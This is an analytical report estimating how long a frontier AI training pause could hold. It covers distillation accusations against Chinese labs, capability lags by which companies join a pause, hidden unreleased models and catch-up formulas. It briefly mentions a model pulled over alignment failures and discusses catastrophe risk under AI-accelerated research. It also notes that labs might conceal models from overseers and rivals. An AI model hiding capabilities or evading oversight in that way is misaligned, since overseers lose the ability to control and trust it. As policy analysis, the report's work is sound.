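The American government joined in the accusations of distillation after Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that sanctions would be "on the table" for covert, industrial-scale distillation that amounted to theft. The National Security Agency issued an advisory on 8 September. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) reports that Anthropic separately traced campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese laboratories. On 30 September OpenAI also accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses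 top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that outside researchers disputed the claims about K3 for lack of evidence, and that some credited Moonshot's own technical innovations. Chinese officials responded privately, telling the US Commerce Department at a July meeting in Chengdu that distillation was a standard technique. They said they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments. Chinese developers have since asked their industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

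Distillation is not illegal, and American companies distil their own models to make smaller ones. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models. Anthropic also alleges that some of the networks used false identities, stolen bank cards and stolen access keys. Clubic's *Privée de puces NVIDIA, la Chine fait travailler ChatGPT et Claude* rightly separates these fraud allegations from the training technique.

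The accusers compete with the companies they accuse, or want to restrict them, and outsiders can't check the accusers' logs. Still, the February claim is specific enough to take seriously as evidence that somebody collected Claude's answers in bulk. It is much weaker evidence that those answers explain how good the resulting models are. Timing weakens the claim about K3 and Fable 5, for example, because Moonshot announced K3 only 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5. Fable 5's answers could probably have affected only the last stage of K3's training.

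### How much distillation helps

Nobody has measured how much of the catch-up comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. EconoTimes notes that the September disclosures do not include an estimate of its role.

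Epoch AI's estimate, the best available, is that distillation can cut the compute a developer needs severalfold, though the evidence is patchy. Smaller Qwen2.5 models trained on R1's outputs needed several times less pre-training compute to reach a given score on graduate-level science questions, and hundreds of times less on a mathematics test. The saving is smaller across a broad range of skills. Olmo 3, an open model trained partly by distillation, beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but other improvements contributed to that.

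If distillation cut the compute a follower needs to a third, other improvements would take about seven months to deliver the same saving at the 6× yearly rate, which excludes distilled models. If that is roughly right, a follower without access to the leader's answers could take around twice as long to catch up. But the threefold figure is only an illustration, and not every follower is short of compute.

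The amount of data involved is plausibly enough to improve a model. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller models with about 4 billion tokens. Anthropic attributes at least 10 million exchanges to MiniMax alone, which could come to 100 billion tokens. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, thinks this much data could meaningfully improve the later stages of training.

A student model's size limits its performance. On the science test, R1 scored 71.5%, a student with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Distilled models may also do well on particular benchmarks and less well elsewhere, which fits the finding that open models do worse on private tests. To get reasoning that works across many kinds of task, a follower still has to run its own reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

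Cyber skills offer an indirect test of whether followers learn from leaders' answers. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so its answers should teach followers little about hacking. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this is why K3 did well on general benchmarks but scored less than half as high as the best American models on exploit development. Epoch AI estimates a longer lag in cyber than in general capability, which fits this explanation.

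CAISI's July tests of GLM-5.2 showed the opposite, with a shorter lag in cyber than in general capability. According to Ruberry, Anthropic warned in September that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 rivalled Claude Mythos at hacking. Z.ai presumably did not get that ability from answers that Anthropic refuses to give. So blocking dangerous answers may delay followers in some subjects, but it does not reliably keep those subjects out of their models.

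Closed developers can make distillation harder by banning suspicious accounts, checking customers' identities and reserving their strongest models for approved users. The last of these is the most effective. It would also help a pause hold, since a leader could stop at a level of capability whose models most followers had never been able to query.

### Published research and hired staff

Besides learning from a leader's outputs, followers learn its methods, as researchers read papers, talk to each other, change jobs and work from small public clues. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of first seeing what it could do and before DeepMind had published the details. The team's system scored 80.3% on a standard test, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and probably used about half as much compute.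 Reasoning models spread in the same way. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the method within about two weeks of OpenAI announcing o1.

Leading developers now publish much less. OpenAI released details of GPT-2's design, data and algorithms in 2019, but almost none for GPT-4 in 2023. According to Pilz and colleagues, advances now spread mainly through leaks, other companies making the same discoveries and, above all, employees changing companies.

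Staff moves also help the leaders. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, and most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there. The leaders can also study what followers publish, including their open-weight models. Epoch therefore doubts that copied research makes up for much of a tenfold difference in compute. It points out that MiniMax and Zhipu AI, the company behind Z.ai, still spend far more on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not spared them the cost of finding out what works.

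Even a follower that learned the leader's whole method on the day of a release would need perhaps three months to train its own model. The lag therefore stays at least that long while the leader keeps advancing. During a pause, the follower faces this delay only once, because the leader makes no progress in the meantime.

A pause would close this route only slowly. The leader would produce fewer new methods to copy, but its existing methods would keep leaking. Staff with nothing to train might also leave for companies still training models, which would speed up the leaks. Stricter secrecy and employment contracts could slow them, but every closed laboratory already has a commercial reason to use both.

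### The follower's own compute

A follower could pass a paused leader mainly by using its own chips and researchers. The developers of most open-weight models have far fewer chips than the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. These figures cover all compute, including experiments and serving customers, so they don't show that each training run was ten times smaller. DeepSeek's R1 probably took about a tenth as much compute as o1, but the estimate for o1 is speculative.

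Epoch tentatively thinks the gap in capability has stayed about the same over time because the gap in compute has. This explanation doesn't apply to large American companies that trail the frontier, such as Meta. They can buy the compute they need, so a shortage would not hold them back in a pause.

Chinese developers depend on American policy. On 16 November 2026 the United States announced that it would further tighten its export controls on advanced chips. According to Clubic, it is also tightening the rules on remote access to American chips, which would affect Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad. Bessent has raised the possibility of adding companies that distil models to the Entity List. American suppliers would then need a licence to sell to them. Epoch mentions smuggling and cloud rental as ways around the controls, and Kratsios alleges that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's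 GB300 chips, which the controls cover.

Epoch thinks the gap between Chinese and American AI is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and China's lag in making its own chips. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, has said that the gap may be widening. Over a longer period, Chinese factories could make up the difference.

Normally, controls that keep a follower's chip supply flat make it fall further behind in compute, because the leader's training runs grow by about 5× a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). During a pause, the leader's runs stop growing, and the compute needed to match its models falls as methods improve. If that requirement falls to a tenth each year, holding a follower to a tenth of the leader's compute delays it by one year, and a two-year delay requires holding it to a hundredth. If the follower's training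 runs also grew by 5× a year, it would make up a tenfold shortage in about seven months instead of twelve.

Leaders also use their own models to speed up research, and have more chips to run them on. Epoch expects this to widen the gap in the coming years even if the difference in compute stays the same. Leaders would lose that advantage as well in a pause that covered AI-assisted research.

### Theft of weights or methods

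Pilz and colleagues warn that competitors, governments or major terrorist groups could break into a leading laboratory and steal a model's weights. American officials accuse Moonshot of a different kind of theft, which involves Claude's answers.

Stealing a leader's weights would eliminate the lag immediately. The thief would have an exact copy of the model without having to train it, and could remove its safeguards. Stealing an unreleased model would close even the part of the gap that distillation can't. The thief could also continue training the model and overtake a paused leader. Stolen methods are less useful because the thief would still need chips and time to train a model.

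There is no public evidence that theft of weights explains any of the lags measured so far. If it did, followers' models would probably look much closer to the leaders'. But the risk of theft would continue throughout a pause, and the laboratory would be guarding the same files for longer. Only better security would make theft harder, and a laboratory could use a pause to improve it.

### Whether followers would slow down

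People disagree about how much followers depend on leaders. One view is that they mostly copy, which fits the cycle SemiAnalysis describes, in which followers reverse-engineer each advance. Epoch notes that the Transformer, the scaling laws and reasoning models all came from Google or OpenAI, which have the most compute. The Shanghai researchers who distilled o1 warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on breakthroughs by others. If this view is right, followers would slow down without a leader to show them what works.

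On the other view, followers would keep improving at nearly the same pace. They do a good deal of original research, partly because a shortage of chips forces them to be efficient. DeepSeek's methods for running models with less memory and for training them to reason are well-known examples, and K3's defenders pointed to Moonshot's innovations. Most of the yearly saving in compute may also come from better data rather than new algorithms. A follower can improve its data without a leader, though some of that data comes from leaders' models.

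The two views predict much the same thing for a follower that is still behind. The paused model is on sale, the method is known to work, and people who helped to build it are changing jobs, so even a follower that can only copy still has plenty to copy. It would probably reach the paused level at about its usual speed, or somewhat faster if the leader's last advance was easy to reproduce. The two views differ on what happens after that.

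The closest thing to a test came in 2023 and 2024, when OpenAI's best public model improved slowly. On the scale that Ho and colleagues use, Anthropic started behind with Claude 2.0, passed GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus, and took the lead from GPT-4o with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Meta, the best open-weight developer, matched that model but did not pass it.

A well-funded closed follower therefore overtook a leader whose public models had nearly stopped improving, while open-weight developers only caught up. This is one episode, and OpenAI had not paused, since it was working on reasoning models at the time. But it suggests that a laboratory with plenty of compute can keep improving its models without a leader to follow.

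Ho and colleagues' model gives a rough estimate of how fast followers with less compute would improve. If a developer's training compute stayed fixed, better algorithms and data alone would raise its models by about 0.3 points a year on their scale, a little over half the frontier's usual 0.55. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 0.1 to 0.5. A follower that got many of its improvements from the leader would improve more slowly than that once it caught up, and one whose chip supply kept growing would improve faster.

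## How the lag depends on who takes part in a pause

The relevant lag is between the best model from the companies that stop training and the best model from those that don't, so it depends on who takes part in the pause. If Anthropic stops alone, its closest follower is OpenAI, but if every American company stops, the closest follower is in China.

The lag for a given group is the number of months since a company inside the pause first matched the score of the best model from any company outside it. A new member can lengthen the lag because it may have reached that score before the other members did, and because its own models no longer count among the outsiders'. On any given date, adding a member never shortens the lag and often leaves it unchanged.

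### The lag by membership

The table applies this to Epoch AI's ECI scores as of 1 September 2026. The last two columns give the lag in months, the first counted to the day the outsider released its model and the second to 1 September.

| Who stops | Best model outside the pause | ECI | First match inside the pause | Lag at release | Lag on 1 September |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI, April) | 161.71 | Claude Fable 5, 47 days later | None | None |
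| OpenAI | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic, June) | 162.48 | No match | None | None |
| OpenAI and Anthropic | Kimi K3 (Moonshot, July) | 157.33 | GPT-5.4 Pro (March) | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Kimi K3 | 157.33 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| Those three, xAI and Meta | Kimi K3 | 157.33 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 | 5.9 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Chinese developers | Grok 4.6 (xAI, August) | 156.15 | GPT-5.3 Codex (February) | 6.2 | 6.8 |
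| Those, xAI and Meta | Inkling-Small (Thinking Machines Lab, July) | 150.17 | GPT-5 Pro (October 2025) | 9.2 | 10.8 |
| All American and Chinese developers | Mistral Medium 3.5 (Mistral, April) | 142.51 | o1 (December 2024) | 16.3 | 20.5 |

If OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused, adding Google, xAI and Meta would not have lengthened the lag, because Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored higher than anything those three had released. Adding the Chinese developers but leaving out xAI and Meta would have lengthened it by less than two months. Only a pause that included all of these developers would have had a lag of nine months. The closest follower outside that pause was Thinking Machines Lab, an American start-up, and the next was Mistral, a French company.

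*AI 2040: Plan A*, by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls on both the US and China to negotiate a deal and stop training frontier models until alignment research has made enough progress, according to Transformer's *AI-driven inflation is a political opportunity*.

The lags in the table are too uncertain to justify the decimals. Epoch's 90% interval for Kimi K3's score runs from 154.74 to 159.70. If the true score is at the bottom of that range, the first American model to match it was GPT-5.2 Pro, and K3's lag at release was 7.1 months. If it is at the top, the first match was GPT-5.5 Pro, and the lag was 2.8 months.

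The table also goes out of date quickly. Including Google in a pause would not have lengthened the lag in September, but Google was back among the leaders by November. Zvi's *AI #195* puts its Gemini 4 Neon at 61 on the Artificial Analysis index, a point behind GPT-6.2 Astra and four behind Fable 5.2. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro had 47. If OpenAI and Anthropic had stopped then without Google, they would have had almost no lead over it. If Google had stopped too, the best outsider would have been Moonshot, about three months behind by Raschka's measure.

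### How long one company stays ahead

OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest run, by o1, lasted a little over three months, according to Epoch AI. Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4 in February 2024. The lead changed hands 17 more times between then and mid-2026, and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks (The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*).

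The seven weeks are how long a single model leads, and the model that replaces it often comes from the same company. In Epoch's September data, the leading model changed 16 times after Claude 3 Opus, but the lead passed to a different company only eight times. OpenAI held it for almost six months, from 11 December 2025 to 9 June 2026, with four models. A company that pauses stops replacing its own models, so it needs to know how long its latest model would stay ahead of rivals.

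In the same data, 12 models held the record score, from o1-mini in September 2024 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. The median wait before another company released a higher-scoring model was 103 days. OpenAI's o3 passed Gemini 2.5 Pro after 16 days, and Gemini 3 Pro passed o3 after 216 days.

Some of the longer waits depend on small differences in score. Anthropic passed GPT-5.2 Pro after 126 days with Claude Opus 4.7, but Opus 4.6 had come within a tenth of a point of it after 56 days. If a rival within one point counts as having caught up, the median wait falls to about nine weeks. One point is less than a month of progress at the frontier and well inside the margin of error, so nine weeks is probably the better estimate.

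Even the nine-week figure holds only if the company is clearly ahead on the day it stops. Fable 5 led GPT-5.5 Pro by less than a point on the ECI in September, and it was slightly behind in Epoch's previous edition of the scores. GPT-6.2 Astra matched Fable 5.2 on the ECI in November, eight days after Anthropic released it. The lead on the Artificial Analysis index also changed hands that autumn. Zvi reported in *AI #192* in late October that Google's newly announced Gemini 4 Carbon had taken first place, and Fable 5.2 took it back about two weeks later.

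So a leading company that pauses alone can expect to stay ahead for zero to about three months. Most of these waits are for OpenAI's models, since it made 10 of the 12.

### Second-tier American laboratories

Meta and xAI are the American companies most likely to catch up with a paused group of three. Studies of open-weight models leave them out because they keep their best models closed, and studies of Chinese models also leave them out.

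On Epoch's May scores, Meta's Muse Spark was two months behind the frontier when it came out on 8 April. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, released a day earlier, was eight months behind because it scored just under GPT-5. By September this six-month difference had disappeared.

| Epoch's scores as of | Muse Spark ECI | Lag (months) | GLM-5.1 ECI | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 155.11 | 2.0 | 149.94 | 8.0 |
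| Mid-2026 | 154.57 | 3.9 | 150.67 | 4.6 |
| September 2026 | 152.56 | 4.6 | 150.85 | 4.6 |

Neither company had changed its model. Epoch AI explains that it fits all scores together, so a model's ECI can shift when new models or test results come in. Muse Spark lost two and a half points and GLM-5.1 gained about one. Both now fall between GPT-5 Pro (150.29) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.06), so they are matched to the same model and get the same lag. Muse Spark still scores 1.7 points higher, which is about six weeks of progress at the frontier's usual rate of 14 points a year. Six weeks is a much safer estimate of Meta's lead over Z.ai in April than six months or zero.

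Later releases left both American companies further behind:

- xAI's Grok 4.20 was 3.0 months behind in February, Grok 4.5 was 6.9 months behind in July, and Grok 4.6 was 6.2 months behind in August.
- Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was 6.9 months behind in July and Muse Spark 1.2 was 5.9 months behind in August.

Kimi K3 was 4.4 months behind when Moonshot announced it in July, so by late summer the nearest follower outside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google was Chinese. That may not last. Meta released a newer model, Muse Wonder, in October. *AI #190*, by Zvi, called some of its benchmarks excellent but said the way Meta presented them looked suspicious and that it was too early to judge. According to scaling01, xAI and Meta are working on models with about 10 trillion parameters, more than three times the size of Kimi K3. A laboratory with that much compute could move from the second tier to the first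 with one good training run, much as Google did that autumn.

### Leads in unreleased models

All of these lags compare release dates. What a pause needs is the distance between the models that companies actually have, which is

true lead = public lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

where each delay is the time between a company having a working model and releasing it.

The best-documented delay of 2026 between staff and public access is Anthropic's. Its staff could use Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February, 42 days before the company announced it on 7 April. The public first got a model of that class 105 days after staff did, when Fable 5 came out on 9 June. scaling01, who took the February date from Anthropic's system card (the safety report published with a model), warns that the version staff had then may not be the one Anthropic later described.

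On 24 February the best public model was GPT-5.3 Codex, with an ECI of 156.22. scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's ECI at about 161. If Anthropic staff had something close to the final version of Mythos Preview that day, Anthropic was nearly five points ahead of the best public model, or about four months of ordinary progress, and nobody outside the company could see the lead.

Who takes part in a pause hardly changes the backward-looking lag, because GPT-5.4 Pro passed Kimi K3's level in public only nine days after Mythos Preview had reached it in-house. It changes the forward-looking lag a great deal. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all stopped training on 24 February, Kimi K3 would have passed the paused group on public scores on 16 July, after 142 days. But K3 was still well short of Mythos Preview, as was every other model from outside the three companies on 1 September, after 189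 days.

An unreleased lead helps a company less if it pauses alone, because its closest rivals have unreleased models too. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI found GPT-5.5 to be the most capable model on individual cyber tasks and only slightly worse than Mythos at carrying out a whole attack. OpenAI must have had GPT-5.5 in-house for at least part of the time that Mythos Preview seemed unmatched.

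GPT-6 Astra's delay is harder to pin down. In mid-July scaling01 presumed, without giving a source, that OpenAI had already finished training GPT-6. If so, OpenAI had the model for about seven weeks or more before it began releasing it on 3 September. The evidence for its successor is firmer. Zvi reports in *AI #188* that OpenAI pulled GPT-6.1 Astra because of alignment failures. The next Astra to reach the public was GPT-6.2 in November, so throughout October OpenAI had built a better model than any it had made public.

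American developers may have been taking longer to release their models for reasons that don't apply in China. OpenAI needed clearance from the US government before it could release GPT-5.6 in July. scaling01 suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models at the time because the law on releasing them was uncertain, and adds that more thorough safety testing could account for another month of delay. If so, Kimi K3 looked closer to the frontier that month than it was.

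Followers have reasons to hold models back as well. A developer may publish only a restricted version, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A closed follower can keep a model for its own research. During a pause, a company about to overtake the leaders might prefer to hide it from them. The leaders would then be relying on public scores that showed a lead they no longer had.

Followers probably delay their releases less on average, because a company that is behind gains customers and attention by releasing quickly. That would make the true lead of OpenAI and Anthropic over Moonshot somewhat longer than the public lag, perhaps by a month or two. But only Mythos Preview has good published dates, and one model from one company is weak evidence for an average.

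### The open-weight lag and the US–China lag

Open-weight models and Chinese models usually lag by the same amount, but the two lags differ when the best Chinese model is closed. Alibaba released Qwen3.7-Max on 19 May 2026 only through its own service, and it scored 153.55 on the ECI. The best open-weight model that day, Kimi K2.6, scored 151.00. Qwen3.7-Max was 5.2 months behind the American frontier, and the open-weight models were 6.0 months behind. A closed model remained the best Chinese model for 58 days, until Moonshot announced Kimi K3. In November, Alibaba's closed Qwen4 Max was behind the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the two lags were the same again.

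They can also differ in the other direction, when the best open-weight model is American. In the summer of 2024 that model was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and China's closest model on the ECI, Qwen2-72B, scored more than three points lower.

Epoch AI puts the average Chinese lag since 2023 at seven months, with a range of 4 to 14, while its studies of open-weight models give averages of three and four months. Most of this difference probably comes from how the studies count the lag. The ends of the Chinese range match the 14 months from GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V2 and the 4.3 months from o1-preview to R1, which suggests that the study counts each lag from the release of the model that the Chinese one overtook. The open-weight studies use the more generous 5% rule, and they also cover different periods.

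In April, DeepSeek estimated that V4 trailed the leading models by three to six months, according to Transformer. That is a longer lag than DeepSeek's benchmark table implied, and closer to Epoch's figures.

Which lag to use depends on what the pause is for. If the aim is to keep a dangerous skill away from criminals, the open-weight lag is relevant. If the aim is to stop a rival country from taking the lead, the US–China lag is better, since a closed Chinese model counts as much as an open one. Neither covers Meta or xAI, so a pause that left those two out would need a separate estimate.

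## Calculating how long a pause could hold

How long a pause could hold depends on how far the nearest developer outside it lags behind the leader, how fast that developer keeps advancing, and whether the leader stops completely or only slows down. The formula below, a simple model devised for this report rather than a published result, combines these factors.

### The basic formula

The formula measures capability in months of the leader's normal progress. One model is six months above another if the leader, at its usual pace, would need six months to get from the lower one to the higher one. A leader working normally therefore gains one month of capability every month.

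The formula needs three numbers:

- L is the leader's lead on the day it stops or slows down.
- r is the follower's speed. At r = 1 the follower moves as fast as the leader normally does, and at r = 2 it moves twice as fast.
- f is the leader's speed during the restraint, which is 0 in a full pause and 0.5 in a half-speed slowdown.

After t months the follower has gained r × t and the leader has gained f × t, so the lead has shrunk to L − (r − f)t. The follower draws level after

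T = L / (r − f)

months. If r is no greater than f, it never draws level.

The table gives T in months for leads of four and eight months. Four months is the average lag Epoch AI reports for open-weight models since January 2026, and eight is CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Leader's speed (f) | Follower's speed (r) | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pause (0) | 0.5 | 8 | 16 |
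| Full pause (0) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Full pause (0) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Half speed (0.5) | 0.5 | Never | Never |
| Half speed (0.5) | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| Half speed (0.5) | 2 | 2.7 | 5.3 |

Against a follower with r = 1, a half-speed slowdown holds twice as long as a full pause, but the frontier keeps advancing. With a four-month lead, the follower catches up after eight months, by which time the leader has made four months' worth of normal progress. The follower still passes the level the leader had reached when the slowdown began after four months, as it would in a full pause.

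Epoch's figure of four months is probably too low for L. L is the distance the follower still has to cover, so the score gap, which equaled nearly seven months of normal progress, is a better guide.

The formula assumes that both speeds are constant, that the leader's decision to stop does not affect the follower's speed, that a single scale captures what matters, and that L includes unreleased models on both sides. The first two assumptions are the weakest.

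### Estimating the follower's speed

Changes in the measured lag show how fast followers have been moving. If the lag stays constant, the follower gains a month of capability per month, so r = 1. If the lag shrinks by half a month every month, r = 1.5. In general,

r = 1 − dL/dt

where dL/dt is the monthly change in the lag.

AISI measured a cyber lag of 6–10 months in 2025 and 4–7 months in mid-2026, so the midpoint fell from 8 months to 5.5. The earlier range covers models released between January and September 2025. The middle of that period is May, about 13 months before Z.ai released GLM-5.2. The lag therefore fell by about 0.19 months per month, which gives an r of about 1.2.

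That estimate is rough because the two ranges overlap. If the lag really went from 6 months to 7, r was about 0.9, and if it went from 10 to 4, r was about 1.5. The estimate also covers only cyber skills.

Epoch's general index gives a lower speed for 2025. There were 216 days between OpenAI's releases of o1-preview and o3, and 372 days between the releases of the open-weight models that passed them, R1 and Kimi K2.5, so r was about 0.6. If models that came within a point of OpenAI's count as matching them, r rises to about 0.7.

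scaling01's forecast that Chinese models would need 11 months to reach Mythos Preview falls in between. When Anthropic announced the model, it was about 10 ECI points above the best Chinese one, which is between eight and nine months of normal progress. That makes r about 0.8.

With leads of four to eight months and r between 0.6 and 1.2, a full pause would hold for 3 to 13 months. How long a slowdown would hold is much harder to predict, because T depends on the difference between two similar speeds. If a leader with a four-month lead dropped to half speed, a follower with r = 1.2 would catch up in less than six months, while a follower with r = 0.6 would need 40 months.

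### A reserve and a danger level

A leader will probably want to restart before the follower has drawn level. If it wants to keep a reserve of m months of lead, the restraint can last

(L − m) / (r − f)

months. Against a follower with r = 1, a leader that wants to keep three months can pause for five months if its lead is eight, but for only one month if its lead is four.

The leader needs a reserve partly because it takes time to notice that a follower is close and to restart training. Each month of that delay shortens the pause by a month. A leader that needs three months to notice and restart would have to set aside three of the four months in the table's second row. The reserve also has to cover errors in the measured lag, which can be several months for a single model, and any model the follower has not released.

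Drawing level may not be the deadline that matters most. Suppose some capability, such as the ability to automate serious cyberattacks, becomes dangerous D months above the point at which the leader stopped. The follower reaches it after

(L + D) / r

months, which is D/r months after it draws level with a fully paused leader. The table uses a danger level six months above the stopping point.

| Lead (L) | Follower's speed (r) | Months until the follower draws level | Months until it reaches the danger level |
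|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 8 | 20 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 16 | 28 |
| 8 | 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 8 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

A company that cares about its position would restart by the time the follower caught up. A government that cares only about the danger could let the pause run until the follower neared the danger level, but the company would have to accept being overtaken. With a four-month lead and r = 1, the two deadlines are six months apart.

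The danger level can also lie below the stopping point, if the leader has already built the dangerous capability. D is then negative, and the follower reaches the danger level before it catches up with the leader. If the leader passed the danger level three months before it stopped, a follower four months behind with r = 1 would reach it one month after the stop. AISI is worried about this case in cyber skills.

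In a slowdown, the leader may itself reach the danger level, after D/f months. At half speed, it would take twelve months to make six months of progress. A follower with r = 1 that began four months behind would get there first, after ten months.

D is harder to estimate than L or r, because people have to agree on which capability is dangerous before anyone can measure the distance to it.

### If followers depend on the leader

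An r measured while the leader was releasing new models includes whatever the follower learned from them. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models this directly, and his is the closest published model to the formula above. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, splits the follower's speed into two parts:

speed = a + δG

Here a is the follower's own research and G is the gap to the leader. The term δG is diffusion, which covers everything the follower picks up from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the gap every month, so it slows as the gap closes. The follower's own research has to do most of the work at the end. If G₀ is the gap when the leader halts, the follower catches up after

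ln(1 + δG₀/a) / δ

months. If the follower was keeping pace before the halt, this is the same as L × (−ln(1 − s)/s), where s is the share of the follower's progress that was coming from the leader. The table gives the result in months for a full pause.

| Share of progress from the leader (s) | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0 | 8.0 |
| 25% | 4.6 | 9.2 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 11.1 |
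| 80% | 8.0 | 16.1 |

If a follower gets half of its progress from the leader, a pause could hold only about 40% longer. For it to hold twice as long, the follower would have to get about 80% of its progress from the leader.

The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival, and that the rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader halted. Gan calculates that for the one-year estimate to be right, 94% of the rival's progress must come from the leader if the lead is four months, 80% if it is six and 58% if it is eight. The estimate therefore assumes that followers depend heavily on leaders, and nobody has measured how much they do.

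Gan's main case uses a six-month lag, a 12-month catch-up and a diffusion share of 81%. These figures imply that the follower's own research is as productive as if it had only 1.7% of the leader's compute. That seems too low for the best Chinese developers, which may have something like a tenth of a leader's compute. In Gan's model, research speed rises with the square root of compute, so a follower with a tenth of the compute would work at about 0.32 of the leader's speed. He finds that followers at 0.27 and 0.42 of the leader's speed would catch up in 9.1 and 7.6 months. On these assumptions, a six-month lead would let a pause hold for eight or nine months.

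Even that may be too long. In the model, diffusion weakens as soon as the gap begins to close, but the earlier evidence on distillation and hired staff suggests that a follower still has plenty to copy while it is behind. It might keep its speed until it had nearly caught up.

Whether a slowdown can preserve a lead depends on the same question. With a constant r of 1, a leader at half speed loses a four-month lead in eight months. In Gan's model, the leader keeps some lead as long as it progresses faster than the follower could through its own research alone, because diffusion shrinks to zero as the follower catches up. In his main case, this would take less than 1% of the leader's compute. But the lead would shrink almost to nothing, so the leader would have hardly any time to respond if the follower sped up.

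Governments could lengthen the pause by slowing either diffusion to the follower or the follower's own research. Gan finds that halving the diffusion rate adds 2.9 months to the 12-month catch-up time, and that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity adds 1.3 months. The larger effect of slowing diffusion depends on the high diffusion share in his main case. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) makes a similar argument for American restraint even if China does not join. It argues that American companies would have weaker models for Chinese companies to distil, and worse algorithms and models for them to steal.

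### When AI speeds up research

The same lag in months is a larger gap in capability when progress is faster. Suppose the length of task that the best models can complete doubles every four months. A follower four months behind can then complete tasks half as long as the leader's, and one eight months behind can complete tasks a quarter as long. If AI did more of the research and the doubling time fell to two months, those followers could complete tasks only a quarter and a sixteenth as long.

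The follower would also cover ground faster once its own models could help with research. If they helped as much as the leader's models had helped the leader at the same stage, the follower would repeat four months of the leader's progress in about four months, and T would barely change. Two things could change it:

- The paused leader's model might still be on sale. The follower could then do its research with a better model than the leader had at that stage. If this made its research 50% faster, a four-month lead would last 2.7 months.
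- The follower might not have enough chips to run many copies of a model as researchers. The leader's last few months of progress would then take it longer to repeat.

Forecasts of how much AI will speed up research vary widely. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by the research organisation Forethought, covers the period after AI systems match top human experts in every part of AI research and start improving AI software themselves. Forethought estimates about a 60% chance that at least three years of progress at the normal rate would happen within one year, and about a 40% chance that it would happen within four months. For ten years of progress, the chances are about 20% within one year and 10% within four months.

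Effective compute, which combines the amount of computation with the quality of the algorithms, has been growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, a four-month lag is a difference of about 2×. If three years of progress happened in four months, a follower four months behind would trail by 1,000×. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* includes an estimate by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase, or six years of progress, might let a developer run about 1,000 times as many copies of its AI, with each copy significantly more capable and thinking four times as fast.

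The amount of AI progress made in a month could vary widely. Gan's scenario runs from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that beats top human experts at nearly everything, and follows an AI Futures Project example in which this takes 18 months at full speed. By Gan's equations, about 6% of that progress happens in the first four months and about 59% in the last four.

A leader that stopped at the end of this period with a four-month lead would look very far ahead. A follower on the same path would close only about a seventh of the gap in the first month, then make most of its gains very quickly. Watching the score gap would give the leader little warning, so it would need a larger reserve than at today's pace.

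There is disagreement about when in this period a slowdown should take effect. The AI Futures Project prefers to slow down late, because rushing is riskier then and better AI makes each extra month more useful for safety research. One of its proposals would let companies use only models that are at least nine months old for AI research, which would slow them more as AI does more of the research.

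Gan finds that slowing late can backfire if a follower is racing. In his scenario, a full-speed race has an 80% chance of catastrophe. Limiting the models used for research raises it to 87%, and capping monthly risk raises it to 97%, because the follower catches up when the models are most dangerous. These percentages rest on assumed risks, chiefly the AI Futures Project's example of a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. But the same problem applies to any slowdown that spends most of its time at the top of the range.

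### Chips that arrive during a pause

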